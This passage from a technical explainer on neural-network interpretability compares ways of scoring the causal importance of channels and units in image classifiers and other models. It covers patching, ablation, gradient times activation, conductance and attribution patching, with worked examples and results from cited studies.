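Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for unnatural patched states in methods that learn which direction in a layer to copy. For each patch, they average natural activations from inputs that have the features the patched state is supposed to represent. During training, they penalize differences between the patched state and this average. On a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty made the patched states more natural without making the interventions less accurate. In a test with artificial data, a measure of the distance between natural and patched states was 0.007 after training on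 the penalty alone, compared with 0.032 after training on behaviour alone. The directions found with the penalty also worked better on new classes.

They acknowledge that staying closer to natural activations doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and that they have no general way to tell harmful unnatural states from harmless ones. The penalty also doesn't help much when testing a single channel, because the experimenter has already chosen what to copy and there is no direction to learn.

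They also suggest checking which later units become active, a safeguard that is easier to apply to a single channel. The experimenter can record each later unit's range over several thousand ordinary photographs, then check whether any units fall outside their range after the patch. If any do, the experimenter can copy the channel together with its most correlated neighbours. If the effect then disappears, it probably depended on the unnatural combination.

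### Checking correlational findings in vision models

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used patching to check a marker they had found by observation. They studied vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. When one of these models sees a blue banana, it may call the banana yellow because bananas usually are. The researchers read off the model's preferred answer at each layer and marked the layer where "blue" first overtook "yellow". They took this reading from the last token, the position where the model produces its answer. (A token is a piece of text or of the picture.)

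They then used this marker to choose a layer and copied that layer's activations from a run on an ordinary yellow banana into a run on the blue one. Copying only the last token's activation changed 0–1% of answers from the picture's colour to the usual one. Copying the activations of all the tokens changed 60–84%, and almost all of this effect came from the image tokens. The last token had been a good place to observe the competition between the answers, but changing its activation at that layer had almost no effect.

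Copying every token's activation at any layer gives the later layers exactly what they would have received from the yellow banana, so the model should start its answer as it does for the yellow banana. The 60–84% therefore doesn't show that the marker had found a special layer. Copying every channel in a layer of VGG-16 would likewise always recover the whole gap. Patching can show what a component does only when the rest of the layer keeps its own activations.

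Lietzow and colleagues used pictures from the same collection, but within each pair they kept the picture the same and changed the question from asking for the object's colour in the picture to asking for its usual colour. With these pairs, copying the last token's activation in later layers changed at least half the answers. The two studies also patched at different depths, so the choice of pair may not explain the whole difference.

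They then patched single attention heads, which move information between tokens, and found that 2.5–4.8% had strong effects. Setting these heads to zero as a group changed 68–96% of the answers based on prior knowledge but only 0.8–7.5% of those based on the picture. Patching and ablation gave consistent results here, and because the heads were removed together, they couldn't substitute for one another.

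In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues intervene on single channels of image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. Their method is closer to ablation than to patching because it doesn't use a second image. It weakens or removes a channel's connections to important units in the next layer and tests whether the class score changes significantly. It starts at the output and works backward, so each layer's important units become the targets for the layer before.

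In four networks trained on ImageNet, removing less than 20% of the channels selected as most important for a class sharply reduced accuracy on that class, averaged over ten classes. Removing half of these channels removed at most 3.8% of a network's neurons. Ahmad and colleagues present their method as an alternative to correlation-based explanations, but they compare it with methods that score parts of the input image. So the experiments don't show how many of the selected channels a correlation ranking would have found.

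No published study seems to have ranked the channels of a convolutional classifier by their correlation with its output and then patched them one by one. Such a study would have to calculate the correlations on the same pairs of pictures it used for patching. Across ordinary photographs, a channel's correlation reflects every feature that varies, including lifts, skiers and snow, but patching with a snow-and-grass pair tests only snow. A ski-lift channel could therefore rank high by correlation and recover none of the difference in output when patched, even though it drives many decisions.

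## Cheaper scores that include a unit's downstream effect

Ablating or patching every unit takes a separate run for each unit and image. A correlation ranking takes only one run per image because it leaves out what later layers do with a unit's activation. For the same reason, it can give the top rank to a unit that has no effect on the output. Several scores need more compute than correlation but less than ablation or patching. They combine a unit's activation with a slope, the rate at which the output changes as the activation rises.

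Backpropagation, the calculation used to train networks, gives the slope of a logit with respect to every unit in a single backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward run, so running both on 10,000 images to score all 4,224 channels of VGG-16 takes about as long as 30,000 forward runs, or 15 seconds at 2,000 images per second. Ablating the channels one at a time takes nearly six hours.

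### Gradient times activation

For a unit with activation h and a logit y, the simplest of these scores is

h × ∂y/∂h

Multiplying a unit's activation h by the slope of the logit with respect to h estimates how much setting the unit to zero would lower the logit, assuming the logit changes linearly with h. The score for a channel is the sum of these products over all positions. If a channel raises the logit by 3 at one position and lowers it by 3 at another, zeroing the whole channel leaves the logit unchanged. The sum is correctly 0, whereas taking absolute values before adding would give 6.

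Replacing zero with another value a gives (h − a) × ∂y/∂h, which estimates the effect of overwriting the unit with a. The score is easiest to compare with a correlation when a is the unit's mean, μ. In the layer just before the logits, the slope is the unit's weight w, so the score is w(h − μ). Its standard deviation over many images is |w|σ, which is the unit's own effect from the covariance formula, without the part that comes from its correlation with other units.

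The score therefore distinguishes units that correlate equally with the output but affect it differently. In the snow example, both units correlate perfectly with the ski-resort logit, but A₁ scores 3 on a snowy picture and A₂ scores 0. In the example o = A − 0.9B, B's correlation with the output is zero, but its slope is −0.9, so B gets a substantial score with the right sign. To rank units over many images, the experimenter averages the absolute scores, as with ablation effects.

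In earlier layers, the score is only an estimate, because the slope is measured at the image's own activations and may change as those activations are reduced to zero. Melander and colleagues also describe the score as prone to noisy fluctuations.

### When the slope at one point misleads

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives a small example of a saturated unit. An input x produces an activation h = 2x, and the output is min(h, 1), which stops rising once h reaches 1. (The paper prints max, but the example only works with min.) A network with ReLU units can compute this cap as 1 − max(0, 1 − h). At x = 1, the activation is 2 and the output is 1. A small change in h doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times activation is also 0. Yet setting the unit to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

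The score can also be too high. If the output is max(0, h − 1) and h is 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, which gives a score of 1.1. Removing the unit can lower the output by only 0.1.

Saturation is another reason to use a logit instead of a probability. The slope of the winning probability is close to zero on images the network classifies with high confidence, so those images would add almost nothing to an average over many images.

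### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, a method for scoring pixels, avoids relying on the slope at a single point. It fades the picture in from a baseline x′, usually black, to the actual picture x, and averages the slope over the fade. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full picture). The scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

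There are two ways to extend this to hidden units, which Melander and colleagues set side by side. One treats a hidden layer as though it were the input and fades all its activations in along a straight line. The other, which Dhamdhere and colleagues named conductance, fades in the picture and follows what happens to each unit:

conductance of unit j = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ) × (dhⱼ/dα) dα

In practice, the experimenter divides the fade into steps, multiplies the unit's slope at each step by the change in its activation since the previous step, and adds up the products. If the slope is constant and the unit's activation is zero on the baseline, both versions equal gradient times activation.

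For the saturated unit, h rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the fade, where the output's slope with respect to h is 1, so this half contributes 1. In the second half, h rises from 1 to 2, but the slope is 0, so this half contributes nothing. The conductance is therefore 1, the same as the effect of removing the unit.

The table compares the scores in three small networks, assuming that activations rise steadily from zero as the picture fades in.

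| Output | Activations | Drop when the unit is set to zero | Gradient times activation | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(h, 1) | h = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, h − 1) | h = 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| min(h₁ + h₂, 1) | h₁ = h₂ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 for each |

The two units in the last row are redundant, since either alone can produce the full output. Single-unit ablation and gradient times activation both score each unit 0. Conductance gives each half the credit and would give an idle duplicate 0, just as the Shapley score did for the two cat units and their idle companion. When conductance and single-unit ablation disagree, the ablation may have missed a unit's contribution.

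Conductance has a weakness: it also counts a unit's effect on the partly faded-in pictures. Suppose the output is max(0, h₁ − h₂). As the picture fades in, h₁ rises to 1, then h₂ rises to 1, and then h₁ falls back to 0. The conductance of h₁ is +1, from its rise, and that of h₂ is −1. Yet on the finished picture the output is 0, and setting either unit to zero doesn't change it. Fading in the activations instead of the picture would give both units 0, but it would pass through internal states that no picture along the fade produces.

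The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black picture, a channel that detects darkness may be most active there, so its conductance measures the effect of switching it off.

### How well the scores agree with ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with ablation in a GoogLeNet classifier trained on ImageNet, using 100 validation images. For each image, they picked the ten filters, out of 5,484, with the highest conductance for the predicted class's logit. They silenced these filters one at a time, by setting each filter's bias to minus infinity, and recorded the drop in the logit. They did the same for the top ten filters by raw activation, by gradient times activation, and by internal influence, which averages a unit's slope over the fade without multiplying it by the change in activation.

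They made a similar comparison on 100 sentences from film reviews, using a smaller convolutional network that classifies text as positive or negative. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each score and the ablation effect.

| Score | Image classifier | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

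Internal influence does poorly because a unit that is inactive on an image can still have a steep slope, even though silencing it changes nothing. In the text classifier, internal influence also tends to have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to its leaving out the numbers that represent the words, a factor that is mostly negative.

The table suggests that multiplying the activation by the slope turns a nearly useless score into a very good one, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the image comparison covers only ten filters per picture. The paper doesn't make clear whether the other scores were tested on conductance's top ten or each on its own top ten. Either way, the comparison can't show whether a score misses influential filters outside those ten, which is the error that matters most to someone who examines only the top of a ranking.

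If all four scores used the ten filters with the highest conductance, this selection may also have lowered the figure for raw activation. A filter can have high conductance because of a high activation or a steep slope. Among the selected filters, those with low activations therefore tend to have steep slopes, which weakens any link between activation and effect.

Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the comparison also favours gradient times activation over conductance, because that score estimates something very close to the effect of silencing one filter at a time. In the redundant network above, ablation and gradient times activation would both indicate that neither unit matters. The 0.92 shows that the straight-line estimate works well for single ablations in this classifier, but it doesn't show which score better describes filters that can compensate for each other.

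The 0.07 is a result for raw activation, not for activation–output correlation. Raw activation ranks the filters by their values on one image, while the correlation ranks them by how their values vary with the output across images. Because ReLU units are never negative, raw activation also can't indicate whether a unit raises or lowers the logit, which a correlation can at least suggest. The figure does show that high activation on an image is a very poor guide to how much the decision depends on a filter.

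Conductance has stronger support from tests that remove several filters together. Silencing filters in order of conductance changed the predicted label after an average of 3.7 filters, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Silencing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label on only five images. Dhamdhere and colleagues do not report the same test for gradient times activation, raw activation or random filters.

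They also used each score to choose filters for a new classifier. For each of four sets of five ImageNet classes, they picked the filters with the highest total scores on training images and trained a linear classifier on those filters' activations alone. With five filters, average accuracy was 68.9% for conductance, 56.9% for gradient times activation, 48.5% for internal influence and 46.5% for raw activation. Guessing would give 20%. With 20 filters, conductance reached 87.8% and gradient times activation 84.4%.

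Like the second classifier in the 2017 paper, this test measures what information the chosen filters contain, so the removal experiments are more direct evidence about causation.

### Grouping channels by what they contribute

Melander and colleagues built a larger method, CODEC (short for contribution decomposition), on scores of this kind. It looks for groups of channels that act together, and in ResNet-50 it works as follows:

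1. They run all 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the network and calculate each channel's contribution to the highest logit, using the picture-fading version of integrated gradients with ten steps. Adding up a channel's contributions over its positions leaves one number per channel and image.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these numbers, one layer at a time. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each image's list of contributions from a few patterns out of a large stock. Each pattern, which they call a mode, is a group of channels with fixed weights. The stock holds three times as many modes as the layer has channels.
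3. For each mode, they record how strongly it is present on every image and correlate that strength with a variable that is 1 for images of a given class and 0 for the rest.
4. They select the mode with the highest correlation for the class, and then either set its most heavily weighted channels to zero or keep only those channels.

Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the "black widow" class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only selected channels produced a network that could still recognize black widows but little else. Over randomly sampled classes, eliminating a class required removing fewer channels with contribution-based modes than with modes learned from activations. Removing the channels of all the contribution-based modes that correlated with dogs in general also stopped the network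 from recognizing dogs.

CODEC still selects by correlation, but it correlates estimates of the channels' effects on the output, which removes the most obvious source of error. For example, the idle snow unit A₂ contributes 0 on every picture, so there is no reason to include it in any contribution-based mode.

Some errors can remain after this change. A channel that raises every logit equally still gets credit for raising the highest one. Melander and colleagues also calculated contributions to the gap between the top two logits, which would exclude such a channel, but they report only that these contributions were similarly sparse and that the autoencoder could reconstruct them well. The modes also use only positive contributions, so they can miss a channel that helps the network by lowering the logit of a wrong answer.

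A unit's contribution, which Melander and colleagues call "a direct causal measure", is estimated from slopes and can differ from the effect of an intervention, as the example with max(0, h₁ − h₂) shows. The removal and keep-only experiments are stronger causal evidence. They compare contribution-based modes with activation-based ones, but don't test the simpler methods of ranking single channels by their activation–output correlation or by their average contribution on images of the class. It is therefore unclear how much of CODEC's success comes from the contributions and how much from the grouping.

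The method worked less well on ViT-B, a vision transformer, where Melander and colleagues treated each internal dimension as a channel and summed its contributions over the image patches. Removing contribution-based groups still did more targeted damage than removing activation-based ones, but the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50. They suggest that summing over patches may not suit how transformers organize information. For two of the three kinds of layer they tested, the possible damage was also limited, since removing an entire layer reduces performance by only about 10%.

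The transformer also gave a clear example of correlation failing to predict causal effect. Modes learned from activations correlated more strongly with the classes than modes learned from contributions did. Yet in the deeper half of the network, removing the activation-based modes from the main stream of token features hurt other classes more than the class they had been selected for. Each measurement used only ten classes with ten images each, repeated six times, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

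On one graphics card, integrated gradients took 4.1 hours for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 and all 50,000 images, and a version of gradient times activation took 1.3 hours. The 16 blocks have 15,104 output channels in total, so ablating each channel separately on every image would take about 755 million runs.

### A ranking that leaves out the slope

A score can do better than chance without including a unit's downstream effect. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, ranked the last-stage channels of ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional classifier, by where they respond in a picture of one Birman cat. The method traces each channel's activation back to the pixels and measures what share of the resulting image's energy falls within a marked region, in this case the cat's tail. Shu then removed channels in that same order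 on every Birman test image and recorded the average probability that the network gave to "Birman".

| Share of channels removed | Highest-ranked first | Random order | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The ranking does not use the slope of the "Birman" output, but it found channels that mattered more than random ones, probably because channels that respond to a distinctive part of the cat are often ones the classifier uses. The difference is modest. The network still gave the right breed a probability of 0.61 after the 717 highest-ranked of the last stage's 1,024 channels were removed. The test also covers only one breed, and the ranking comes from one region of one photograph.

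Shu did not compare this ranking with gradient times activation. The comparison would be easy in the last stage, because weight times activation gives each channel's exact effect on the logit when the classifier is linear in the channel averages. Shu uses such a classifier elsewhere in the paper.

Another of Shu's experiments shows how ranking channels individually can fail when they are redundant. Shu kept 2% of the channels and trained a new linear classifier on them to label CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The channels with the most activation energy gave 80.2% accuracy, no better than the 80.7% for random channels. Adding channels one by one, each chosen for the variance that those already selected could not predict, gave 82.2%. Because each classifier was trained from scratch, these figures again measure only the information in the channels.

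### Estimating a patch from the slope

Attribution patching applies the same shortcut to activation patching. The experimenter runs the clean and altered pictures once each, then makes one backward pass on the altered run. The estimated effect of copying a unit's clean activation into that run is

(clean activation − altered activation) × ∂M/∂h

where M is the outcome, such as the gap between two logits, and the slope comes from the altered run. Gradient times activation is the special case in which the copied value is zero, with the sign reversed.

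For 512 channels and 1,000 pairs of pictures, 1,000 backward passes replace 512,000 patched runs. In the ski resort example, the estimate for channel A is (3.0 − 0.5) × 1.2 = 3.0, exactly what patching gives, because those channels feed directly into the logits. In earlier layers, the estimate can fail in the same ways as gradient times activation. If a later unit computes max(0, h − 1), and h is 0 on the altered picture and 3 on the clean one, the slope on the altered run is 0, so the estimate is 0 even though copying the clean activation raises the later unit from 0 to 2.

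Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching estimates with real patching in two robot-control models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. These models take camera pictures and a written instruction and produce movements. They kept the pictures the same and altered the instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right", using a synonym or deleting the text. Using 10,000 steps of recorded robot tasks, they calculated the estimate for each layer of the part that generates movements, then patched some of those layers. They measured the effect on the model's error in predicting the recorded movement.

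In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and real effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the rank correlation was 0.097. The worst errors came from reversed directions. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but real patching gave effects of roughly −0.05 to −0.35, so the estimates had the wrong sign and were tens or hundreds of times too small. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.251.

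Wulff and Cangelosi attribute the failure to nonlinear steps between the patched layer and the output, which a straight-line estimate ignores. The problem may be smaller in an image classifier, because a straight-line estimate works best for small changes and they replaced the output of a whole attention layer. Copying one channel out of 512 is usually a much smaller change. But the two models were built for the same purpose and tested on the same tasks, and no one could have told from the estimates alone which set to trust.

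Anyone who uses a slope-based score on a new network should therefore test part of the ranking with real interventions. Patching 50 channels of a layer on 1,000 pairs takes 50,000 runs, or 25 seconds at 2,000 images per second. Half of the 50 should come from the top of the ranking and half should be chosen at random from the rest, because a saturated unit can have a large effect but a slope of zero, which puts it near the bottom.
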